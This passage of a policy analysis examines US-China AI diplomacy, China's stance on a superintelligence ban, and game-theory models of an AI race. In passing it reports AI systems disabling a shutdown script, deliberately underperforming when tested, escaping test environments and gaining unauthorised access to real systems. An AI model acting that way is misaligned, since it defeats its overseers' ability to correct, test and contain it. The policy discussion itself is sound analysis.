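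The panellists saw room to cooperate with Americans on safety through the dialogue and the incident channel that the two governments had announced in September. Gong proposed that both sides agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. Gao said that cooperation would speed AI progress. Although that is a good reason to talk, it is an awkward starting point for an agreement to stop.

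### How much of a test was it?

China turned down something very different from an American offer of a ban, though people who already doubt that it would join one could cite these months as proof. Amodei and Altman run companies, and neither can lift an export control, admit Chinese inspectors to American data centres or bind his competitors. If Xi had announced that he accepted the September plan, there would have been nobody on the American side to sign it, because Trump had rejected a slowdown the day after the essay appeared and later called fears of human extinction from AI a "hoax".

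The appeal was also tied to measures that Beijing had opposed for four years, so a Chinese official who liked the idea of a slowdown would have found it hard to say so without seeming to accept those measures. China's response to Altman's and Musk's support doesn't give a cleaner comparison, because Xinhua presented Guo's remarks as a reply to all three men and Global Times treated the technology companies as a single group.

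Amodei hoped that China would cooperate while the United States kept its controls and widened its lead. The Chinese public response was almost entirely hostile, which is some evidence against that combination. Supporters of leverage can fairly answer that the lead in 2026 was too small to persuade anyone, and that nobody offered China relief from the controls in return for slowing down. But the second point also counts against the way Amodei and Anthropic have argued for leverage, since a restriction gives Washington bargaining power only if Washington is willing to lift it.

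Gao's and Gong's remarks are probably a better guide to China's reasons than the editorials, because they discussed what regulators should do about the technology rather than what Americans were doing. They are still the opinions of two advisers at a public event. A Chinese scientist who privately favoured a halt would have had little to gain by saying so there, since China had no offer to consider and the foreign ministry had already stated its position.

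### Gao's exception and what a ban would forbid

Gao's exception overlaps with the danger that Scher and colleagues want a ban to prevent, a very capable AI with goals nobody chose. Gao's restrictions would apply to a system that rewrote its own goals, and very likely to one that kept redesigning itself beyond what its makers intended.

But Gao would restrict systems for what they can do, while MIRI's draft restricts training before anyone knows what the resulting model can do. Under the draft, no one may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, however well behaved it turned out to be. Gao would presumably allow a much larger run if the developer expected the model to stay within its design. He would apparently also allow a superintelligence that reliably did what it was told, which a ban would forbid.

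Gao's approach depends on recognising a dangerous system in time. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean and the session's moderator, warned that even frontier developers might be unable to predict when a model will exceed the limits they set for it. MIRI's draft sets its limits so low because of similar uncertainty. If Xue is right, a regulator who took Gao's exception seriously might have to stop some training runs as a precaution, which would be closer to a ban than Gao seems to want.

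The scope of Gao's exception also depends on what "design limits" means. Chen notes that Anthropic disclosed in September four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. On a broad reading, those models had already gone beyond their design, and the exception would cover some of the most advanced AI in use. On a narrow reading, it would cover only a system that visibly altered its own goals, and Chinese companies could carry on almost as before.

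Recursive self-improvement may be the easiest issue for the two sides to agree on. Amodei wants a legal speed limit on it, China's new framework lists it as a risk, and the Hong Kong panellists agreed that the industry is already dealing with it. A joint limit would be much narrower than a ban, because companies could keep training larger models as long as people direct the research. It might also be harder to verify. Inspectors can count chips and measure a data centre's power use, but they would have to examine companies' internal research to find out whether AI or people are designing the next model.

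## What have the two governments agreed on while competing?

The American and Chinese governments have agreed on several things about AI since the chip controls began in October 2022, under both Biden and Trump, and sometimes within days of new American restrictions. American dominance policy therefore doesn't rule out all agreement with China. But all of these agreements required little of either country. None is a treaty, and none has stopped either country from training a model.

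### Talks and statements in 2024

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to have their officials discuss AI. The officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after the Americans had said that their technology controls weren't up for negotiation. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and both sides called the talks constructive. They issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office. On the day of the talks, Biden announced that the tariff on Chinese semiconductors would double to 50%.

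The Geneva talks bound neither government and required little of either, but they show that nineteen months of chip controls had not stopped China from discussing AI with the United States. China does sometimes break off talks to punish Washington. Two months after Geneva, it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. There is no public sign that it has done the same to AI talks because of chips, although the dispute over controls may be one reason the Geneva group never met again.

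At the United Nations, each country supported the other's resolution on AI. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American text on safe and trustworthy AI, with China among more than 120 co-sponsors. In July it adopted a Chinese text on helping poorer countries develop AI, with the United States among more than 140. Such resolutions are only recommendations. Both texts leave out military AI, and neither limits how capable a system may become. The Chinese text also calls for a business environment that doesn't discriminate between countries. Beijing could easily read that as a criticism of export controls, which the United States kept after co-sponsoring the text.

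The most specific agreement of 2024 came on 16 November, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment, but it isn't legally binding and has no means of verification. The United States didn't have to change its nuclear policy, which had required a human in such decisions since at least 2022, and there was no sign that China planned to hand them to a machine. Sixteen days after the meeting, the Commerce Department published the December chip controls.

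### The first AI talks under Trump

The next official AI talks that either government announced came almost two years later, as part of a trade negotiation. Vice Premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York on 20 September 2026, according to China Economic Net's *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026). Four days later, China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism, as Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats from the two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva, outside that mechanism.

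Moving AI into the trade talks could help or hinder a later agreement on limits. Bessent and He also negotiate tariffs, so they could trade a concession on AI for one on something else. But they have many other issues to settle, and a deal on soybeans or rare earths is much easier to reach than one on training runs.

In New York, the Americans proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. They made this proposal while keeping US chip controls in place. Xi came to Washington that week hoping to loosen those controls.

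### Trump's post and Xi's reply

On 24 September, hours before receiving Xi at the White House, Trump posted that "super intelligence" would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He added, "That is China's position also," and "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) presents the post alongside the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the 90-minute meeting that followed.

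According to Beijing's account, Xi told Trump that AI must stay under human control and that the two countries should work together to prevent its misuse and abuse. He accepted that they might compete but wanted them to "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". In the same account, Trump agreed that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. The White House had not published its own account by the next morning, so Beijing's was then the only version of what Trump said in private.

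Trump was partly right about China's position. Beijing had rejected the American AI leaders' call for a slowdown less than two weeks earlier, and Trump had rejected it too. Both governments wanted to keep the pace of development roughly as it was. But Xi was also asking for joint work on risks, which goes further than leaving AI to American prosecutors, and he did not want the chip controls to stay as they were.

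Xi's phrase about human control is further from a ban than it sounds. It rules out building a superintelligence only if nobody could control one, and Xi didn't say whether he believes that. Someone who expects engineers to solve the control problem could accept the phrase and build one anyway. Because the phrase commits Xi to nothing specific, he could use it with people on either side of that question.

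### Two texts of one agreement

The White House published the results of the summit late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own list the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages on AI, which match closely except for the name and the date:

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
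| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese government kept writing "AI" afterwards. Either Xi's officials had agreed to something smaller, such as letting the Americans use their own term, or they had agreed to the change and did not follow through.

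The mismatch in names hardly matters when everyone knows that both texts are about AI in general. It would matter in a ban, where the definition of superintelligence determines what companies may build. It is also a reason to be careful when only one government reports what both have agreed.

### What the incident channel commits them to

The published texts leave out most of what would make the channel work, though some people have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz pointed out in September that nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough to use it, or what each side would have to tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

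In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. It isn't clear whether Washington would have to tell Beijing about such an incident. If so, using the channel could put the reporting government at a disadvantage, because its rival would learn from an honest report what a model can do and where a company's security failed. As things stand, either government can avoid this disclosure by deciding that an incident wasn't serious.

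At least some people on the Chinese side wanted firmer rules. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the US and China discuss in November's AI dialogue?") that the mechanism must not remain a verbal promise. It wanted the November round to settle which incidents the governments must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a government fails to report one. It wrote that the governments would first have to agree on what counts as a major risk and which behaviour means that a model is seriously out of control. Someone involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that time had been very short in September and that the two sides planned to take up specific problems in November.

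A definition of "seriously out of control" that both governments accepted would also be useful for a ban, because they would have to describe what they are trying to prevent. But the account speaks for state media, not the negotiators, and it asked for reporting rules rather than limits on what companies may train.

The summit also sped up work on military crisis communications but produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Analysts told CBS News that the working groups could still stop disputes from escalating. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI for competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

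### New chip rules before Shenzhen

The two governments kept talking through the autumn while they argued about restrictions. In a video call on 6 November, they agreed to use their trade talks to manage their differences, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026). He Lifeng also expressed "serious concern" to Bessent and Greer about recent American measures during the call.

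Four days later Bessent described the dialogue in a speech in New York. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two governments to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted them to discuss how to keep human judgement "firmly in command" of the technology. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development. Exchanging test methods would probably make both countries' models safer, and neither country would give up much unless a method revealed how a company's own model worked.

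The American rule on overseas data centres took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi's ministries protested against the rule, but he still met Trump and, as far as the public accounts show, did not refuse to discuss AI.

### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). He gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives the phrase as "minimum guardrails" and reports that the two men talked about superintelligence without discussing what it means. Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so this report is not evidence that they discussed the systems a ban would forbid.

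The same day, Trump told the gathering that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, as EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two positions are compatible if he meant guardrails between only the two countries. A ban led by Washington and Beijing could start that way, but it would eventually have to cover everyone else.

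In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump lists farm products, energy and "super intelligence" as areas for more cooperation. The account does not mention guardrails. The two sides agreed to write an action plan for their relationship as a whole.

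Bessent made the broadest claim about Shenzhen in a television interview on 20 November, when he said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes a narrower version from the same interview, that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved.

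The first version would cover a drone that picks its own target, and would probably force both armed forces to change their plans. A 2023 Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which leaves room for weapons that fire without human approval. The second version would let an AI choose every target once a general had approved the operation, and commanders would be unlikely to object to it.

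Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contains either version. A week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The Lima statement was narrower, but both governments published it. So far, the claim about Shenzhen is one American official's description of a private conversation. After the confusion in September over what to call AI, it needs a Chinese text to support it.

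In the same interview, Bessent made clear that the United States had conceded nothing on chip sales or remote access. He said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, but that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". He evidently thinks the United States can try to win the race and still agree with China on a few things.

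### Did the November round take place?

By early December, there was no clear public sign that the promised round of the AI dialogue had taken place or been cancelled. On 24 November, a caption in Abiri's article in the Chinese magazine Caixin still described the next round as due that month. Abiri suggested that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

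The governments may have held the round quietly. They could also count the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen as the round, because Bessent had said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue. If the round was delayed, the new chip rule could be the cause, but so could a busy month or the lack of anything ready to sign. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, which gives officials another deadline.

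### From a hotline to a ban

American dominance policy doesn't prevent every agreement. China discussed AI, supported an American resolution, made a joint statement on nuclear weapons and accepted an incident channel while Washington restricted its access to chips. In September it cooperated even though Xi hadn't obtained the looser controls he came for. These cases count against the prediction that China would refuse to discuss a ban while the controls last.

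Rival governments often sign agreements that commit them to little, and a government that accepts a hotline may still refuse to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. The agreements so far cover roughly the beginning of the path that Scher and colleagues imagine, in which the two leaders make a joint declaration and their governments later notify each other of major training runs. The incident channel resembles the second step but requires much less, because a warning after an accident reveals something that has already gone wrong, while notice of a training run would reveal what a country plans to build next. If Beijing and Washington agreed to give that notice while the chip controls remained, it would be much better evidence that rivals can accept a ban than anything they have signed so far.

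It is also impossible to tell from the record how much the controls matter, because they were in force during all of these talks. Without them, China might have accepted more, or it might equally have accepted the same small steps, since Washington didn't publicly ask for larger ones.

Trump has been more reluctant in public than Xi to cooperate on AI. He opposed global rules in September and again in November, while Xi called for coordination both times. Xi took no risk by appearing more willing, because Trump was unlikely to offer cooperation on a large scale and no American president has proposed to Xi that both countries stop developing superintelligence.

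## Would China accept limits if American policy were different?

China has agreed to small steps on AI while American chip controls stayed in force. Nobody has tested whether it would agree to large ones if Washington dropped the controls and stopped talking about winning. There are three main views of what would happen:

- American policy is the main obstacle. Beijing worries enough about AI to accept strict limits, but not from a country that is trying to hold China back. If so, Chinese officials should be asking for limits on powerful AI and blaming Washington for making them impossible.
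- American policy is one obstacle among several. Beijing also cares about growth, secrecy and independence, so a friendlier Washington could get modest limits but probably not a ban. If so, Chinese documents should contain both real worry about AI and reasons to keep building it.
- American policy is mostly a pretext. Beijing would refuse anyway and finds it convenient to blame Washington. If so, its ambitions should be older than the chip controls, and when Washington removes one grievance, Chinese officials should find another.

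### How worried is Beijing about losing control of AI?

Since at least September 2024, Chinese regulators have been planning for AI that escapes human control. That month TC260, the national committee that sets China's cybersecurity and AI standards, published a safety framework in which it did not rule out a future AI that obtains resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control. A year later it added a scenario in which AI makes a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

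The third edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), relies less on imagined futures and lists behaviour that the industry has already reported. Some models disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, deliberately did worse when they noticed a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. The committee also warns that AI has begun to accelerate its own improvement, and that people need to watch whether it outruns their ability to predict and control it. In August 2026 a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, also got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

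But TC260 isn't proposing to stop AI development. In the same framework, it calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority", and none of its five governing principles limits how capable a system may become. On catastrophic risks, it promises only to study principles that everyone could accept. Supporters of a ban worry about too much compute, but TC260 lists foreign export controls as a risk because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software.

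The framework isn't binding either. In an interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) ("AI safety governance, upgraded again!"), Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, described it as a standard that regulators can hold companies to. Regulators have been more specific about AI agents, which act with less supervision than chatbots. In May 2026 they told developers to improve how they detect and block improper behaviour by agents, and said users should still make the final decision.

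The strongest warning came from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, which published an article in November 2026 about an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. The article didn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. But it appeared in the same week that Washington tightened its chip controls, so Party writers evidently don't need good relations with the United States to warn publicly about extinction.

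Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), the dangers he described were political subversion, cyberattacks, espionage, foreign restrictions on technology, laws that lag behind, and changes in warfare. He did not include AI escaping its makers' control. He also named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as threats to China's critical infrastructure.

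Chen responded to these fears by calling for more research into chips and software, faster legislation and a platform to monitor risks. In the part of his essay translated in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026), he calls innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement". A minister with the same fears could instead find a ban attractive, since it would stop American companies from training even better hacking models. But Rao (2026) noted in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that China was dismissing American calls for a slowdown while warning about AI.

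### Which of the worried people hold power?

MIRI, which wants a ban, collected Chinese statements about AI risk in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). It concluded that China has consistently signalled a willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. That is a fair reading of the statements, but engaging on governance requires much less than stopping. The people who have raised concerns also differ greatly in how much power they have:

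| Speaker | Position | Concern | What he called for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | President and Party leader | Loss of control | Laws, monitoring, early warning and a global framework |
| Ding Xuexiang | Vice premier | "Reckless competition" among countries | Robust rules, with the United Nations at the centre |
| Chen Yixin | Minister of state security | Subversion, hacking and spying | A monitoring platform, new laws and work on chips |
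| Zhang Jun | Ambassador to the UN in 2023 | AI as a "runaway wild horse" | The ability to "press the stop button at critical moments" |
| Zeng Yi | Scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Human extinction | A pause in giant AI experiments |

Xi could commit China to a ban but hasn't proposed one. Zeng, who has the least power of the five, is the only one who has asked developers to stop, by signing a March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause. Zhang was talking about keeping control of AI systems throughout their life when he used the phrase "stop button." That isn't support for a ban, because a government can want an off switch for every powerful AI and still allow people to build them.

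On 29 April 2026, at Senator Bernie Sanders's invitation, Zeng and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University spoke by video to an audience at the US Capitol, discussing runaway AI with two American colleagues. Zeng said there was no scientific evidence or practical method for keeping superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophe. Xue complained that existing agreements on AI were fragmented and less effective than they should be. Neither could make an offer on Beijing's behalf. But academics at state institutions would probably not have accepted the invitation if their government had strongly objected, so Beijing seems willing to let Americans hear this argument from Chinese experts.

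Brian Wong, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, suggested three next steps for the two governments in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (Wong, 2026). They could agree on warning signs that a model could threaten humanity, work together against dangerous agents built by criminals or extremists, and open up academic exchange. None of these steps would stop a training run, but agreed warning signs could help governments decide when to stop one.

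Xue and Zeng also help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which started in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), the most detailed account of CnAISDA, found that it mainly represents China abroad. It is a network of existing institutions, with Tsinghua at the centre, and it doesn't test frontier models itself, though several of its members do.

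The association's leaders say the government supports them. Singer and colleagues find this credible but can't say exactly what the relationship is. They think Beijing backs the association mostly because it wants a role in international discussions. Still, Xue is an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet, and another leader, Fu Ying, is a former vice foreign minister. If Chinese leaders became more frightened of superintelligence, they would already have respected people with government ties to advise them.

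### Reasons to refuse under any American policy

In July 2017, five years before the first broad chip controls, China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. MIRI cites the same plan as an early sign of China's willingness to engage on governance. A government can evidently want both to lead in AI and to engage on its governance, so China's interest in governance isn't evidence that it would stop trying to lead.

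The plan's date suggests that the controls didn't create this ambition. But the United States had blocked sales of Intel chips for Chinese supercomputers in 2015, so American policy may still have contributed to it.

China's broadest AI policy today is AI Plus, launched in 2025. Cowhig summarises it as covering science, industry, consumer products, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Much of it could continue under a ban, because factories and hospitals could keep running existing models. But it also includes automated research and development, which needs very capable AI, and Beijing is presumably counting on better models in the other areas too.

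Singer and colleagues judged in 2025 that Chinese leaders' immediate priority was to promote AI innovation for economic growth. Gao Wen likewise prioritized development when he rejected a slowdown in December 2026. Ending the chip controls might strengthen this objection, since Chinese companies could do more with AI if they could buy better chips.

Chen's ministry would very likely also object to American inspectors in Chinese data centres, given that his essay warns about foreign intelligence agencies that use AI to collect state data and trade secrets. China hasn't proposed independent monitors inside its own AI companies either, although The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments. However, China has admitted foreign inspectors under some earlier treaties.

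American policy strengthens some of these objections. China would guard its data centres from any foreign government, but it has more reason to fear inspectors whose government has set out to weaken its chip industry. A less hostile American policy could therefore make inspection easier to accept, though still unwelcome. But no change in American policy would make Chinese leaders want less growth.

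### Is China racing to superintelligence?

If China were already racing to build superintelligence, that would give it a much stronger reason to refuse a ban than any grievance about chips. The best evidence suggests that its government isn't racing, though Chinese companies look more ambitious than they did a year ago.

Sheehan told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Xi sees AI as a technology that helps a huge number of industries. He said that Americans, unlike China's political leaders, have always judged each advance by whether it means AGI is close. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, also found Chinese officials focused on widespread domestic use that they can monitor and steer. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says Chinese developers compete on other kinds of progress because of constraints on their industry and Beijing's priorities.

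Beijing's behaviour fits this account. In 2025 it discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to sell. A government that thought the first country to build superintelligence would rule the world would probably have encouraged them to buy as many as they could.

Some Chinese companies, however, are pursuing AGI or AI that improves itself. According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors at a closed meeting in May 2026 that he was devoted to building AGI. Moonshot also names AGI as its goal. In June, *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were trying to catch up with Anthropic on self-improving AI. By November, Z.AI wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

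Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics described himself to Thompson as an outlier for thinking that Chinese firms take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe. These statements suggest that he is right, though companies might also say such things to attract investors and researchers. None of the statements commits the Chinese state, but Beijing has let the companies continue their work.

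AGI isn't necessarily superintelligence, however. Thibodeau's impression is that Chinese companies have started to believe in AGI but not in AI far more capable than people. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whose essay Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans more often expect a sudden leap as AI writes better AI. She suspects that people in each country imagine a future that suits what it already has, which is factories and robots in China and chips in the United States.

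If Qian is right, a shortage of chips may partly explain Chinese restraint. Selling China many more chips could reduce its distrust of Washington, but it could also make a software-driven race look more feasible to Chinese companies. People who expect looser controls to bring a ban closer have to assume that the gain in trust would outweigh this second effect.

A company could also build superintelligence without its founder intending to. If AI takes over most of the company's research, the resulting models could surpass human ability.

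### Would a ban be cheap for a country that isn't racing?

In one way, a ban should suit China very well. If its leaders don't plan to build superintelligence, they would give up nothing they want, and the United States, the country most likely to build it first, would have to stop. The United States would seem to lose more, because it has far more compute and its companies have been more open about intending to build superintelligence.

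But a ban like MIRI's would also stop China from training ordinary models, since even DeepSeek's two-year-old V3 exceeded the draft's limit. A Chinese company that wanted a somewhat better model for running factories might be unable to train it. How much China would give up therefore depends mostly on how much computation its ordinary AI plans require, even if nobody in Beijing wants a superintelligence.

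A government that thinks superintelligence is far off would also see little benefit in a ban, even if the limits were mild. It would have to accept inspectors and a cap on training now to prevent something it doesn't expect for decades, if at all.

China might also find coming second acceptable. Thompson quotes Chorzempa as saying that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers, who think American companies are dealing with the hard problems of security and alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) and that they can build on the results. A country with this strategy benefits when the leader keeps going, and a ban would stop the work it hopes to copy.

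Being a follower is only safe if the leader can't use superintelligence to disable everyone else. Bessent has argued that the leader could, by destroying a rival's cyber and nuclear capabilities and keeping that rival permanently subservient. Sheehan doubts this and told Thompson that nuclear specialists find the idea very hard to accept. If Chinese leaders share Sheehan's doubts, they can let Americans go first and catch up later. If they come to agree with Bessent, they might want a ban, but they might also start racing.

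Zeng's argument supports a ban more directly. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, it would be equally dangerous to China and the United States, whichever built it first. A Chinese leader who believed this would have a strong reason to want a ban even while Washington refused to sell China any chips.

### Which view fits the evidence best?

American policy is probably one obstacle among several, and not the largest. Chinese officials complain that Washington prevents them from developing AI, not that it prevents them from limiting AI, as one would expect if American policy were the main obstacle. No Chinese leader in MIRI's collection of promising signals offers to cap training in exchange for chips.

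Those who see American policy as the main obstacle to a ban can reply that governments rarely offer concessions before anyone asks for them, and that Washington has never asked. This makes China's silence much weaker evidence than a refusal would be. But Chinese leaders have made many other AI proposals without being asked, including one for a world organisation, and none was for a limit on capability.

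The pretext view explains why China's ambition predates the export controls. It explains less well why officials repeat the grievance where it has little diplomatic use. TC260 listed export controls among the technical risks for Chinese developers, alongside faulty software components and badly managed agents. Together with Beijing's reluctance to buy American chips, this suggests that officials mean what they say about American policy. They could still refuse a ban after the policy changed, because their complaint may be sincere without being their deciding reason.

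The largest obstacle is probably that Chinese leaders don't yet think superintelligence is close enough, or uncontrollable enough, to justify giving up growth. Scher and colleagues held this view in mid-2025. Chinese warnings have become more specific and alarming since then, but the leaders still respond with monitoring, standards and laws.

American policy would matter more if China's leaders came to fear superintelligence. They would then have to decide whether to trust American inspectors and whether a ban would leave China behind for good. After years of American chip controls and talk of dominance, they might refuse a ban even if they wanted one.

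Washington could help show which of the three views is right by offering to relax particular chip controls if both countries placed the same verified limit on recursive self-improvement. If Beijing accepted quickly and then showed interest in stricter limits on similar terms, American policy would probably have been the main obstacle. If it bargained for weaker inspections or industry exemptions, it would have other concerns as well. If it raised a new grievance each time Washington addressed an old one, its complaints would be mostly a pretext.

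China could also provide evidence of its willingness to accept limits without any American offer. If Beijing set a binding limit on how far its own companies may automate AI research while the chip controls remained, that would show that its fear of AI had outweighed both its wish for growth and its distrust of Washington. Its present frameworks already contain the warning that would justify such a limit, so the evidence to look for is a rule that forces a Chinese company to stop a project it wants to continue.

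## Would an American first move change China's choice?

Chinese leaders might prefer a ban to a race and still refuse to stop, because they expect the United States to keep going. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each side prefers that both stop but will stop only if it expects the other to. An American first move could then change China's choice by giving its leaders a reason to believe that the United States will stop too. But if Chinese leaders would most like to race while the United States holds back, the same move would let them do so.

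### A worked example

The table shows how much China might value each outcome. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how Chinese leaders would rate these outcomes.

| | United States restrains | United States races |
|---|---|---|
| China restrains | 4 | 0 |
| China races | 3 | 2 |

Mutual restraint is slightly better for China than racing alone, because if China races it could lose control of what it builds. The worst outcome for China is to restrain itself alone, because the United States might build superintelligence and use it against China.

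Let p be the probability Chinese leaders assign to the United States restraining itself. On average, restraint is worth 4p to China, while racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is at least as good as racing only if 4p is at least 2 + p, which means p must be at least two thirds. Leaders who put the chance at 60% would race, even though they like mutual restraint best. An American first move could change their choice by raising p above two thirds.

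Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5 to China instead of 3, perhaps because its leaders are confident that they could control a superintelligence. Racing is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p for any p. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. China would race even if it were certain that the Americans had stopped for good, because racing alone is worth 5 to it and mutual restraint is worth 4.

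A first move would fail here unless verification and penalties made racing alone less attractive. Suppose inspectors have a chance q of catching a secret Chinese project early enough for the United States to start racing again, which would leave China with a payoff of 2. Cheating is worth 5(1 − q) + 2q, or 5 − 3q. Once the chance of detection exceeds one third, cheating is worth less than the 4 that China gets from mutual restraint. At two thirds, its value falls to 3, which restores the original game. A penalty such as losing access to foreign chips would lower the value of cheating further.

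American dominance policy could affect this calculation in two ways. It probably makes Chinese leaders think American restraint is less likely, which lowers p. It may also make them expect worse treatment if they stop and the Americans don't, which would raise the p they need before stopping. If stopping alone is worth −6 to China instead of 0, the original game requires p to be at least eight ninths.

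### Assurance game or prisoner's dilemma?

Published models differ on which game the two countries are playing, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about the danger. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, gives a rule for telling the two games apart. In its model, each country chooses between a careful pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that reaches AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c for the added risk of catastrophe.

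When both countries are careful, each has an even chance of finishing first. If one accelerates, the careful country's chance drops to x and the accelerating country's rises from 0.5 to 1 − x. Accelerating against a careful rival therefore gains a country (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is greater than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, with payoffs ordered as in an assurance game.

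Under their payoffs, a country should stay careful if it thinks the chance that its rival will also stay careful is at least the gain from accelerating divided by c. Suppose that finishing first is worth 8 more than finishing second, and that accelerating raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 75%. The gain is then 25% of 8, or 2. The country needs to be two-thirds sure that its rival will stay careful if c is 3, as in the worked example, but only 10% sure if c is 20.

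This suggests that China's choice depends heavily on how bad it thinks coming second would be. If its companies can copy an American breakthrough within months, A is hardly bigger than B, and China gains little by accelerating. If the winner could keep everyone else permanently subservient, as Bessent has argued, the gain would be enormous, and only a very high c would deter China from accelerating.

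Abraham and colleagues assume that one country will certainly build AGI, and that both countries choose at the same time and agree about the risks. They don't model a ban, and they leave games in which one country moves first to future work. But in every version they analysed, a country wants to accelerate if it expects its rival to, so even two governments that fear catastrophe need some way to check on each other.

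They also consider countries that choose repeatedly. The threat of future retaliation can then keep a country careful even if it would gain by accelerating once. But the threat works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. If the race could end next year, there is little time left to punish a country that cheats.

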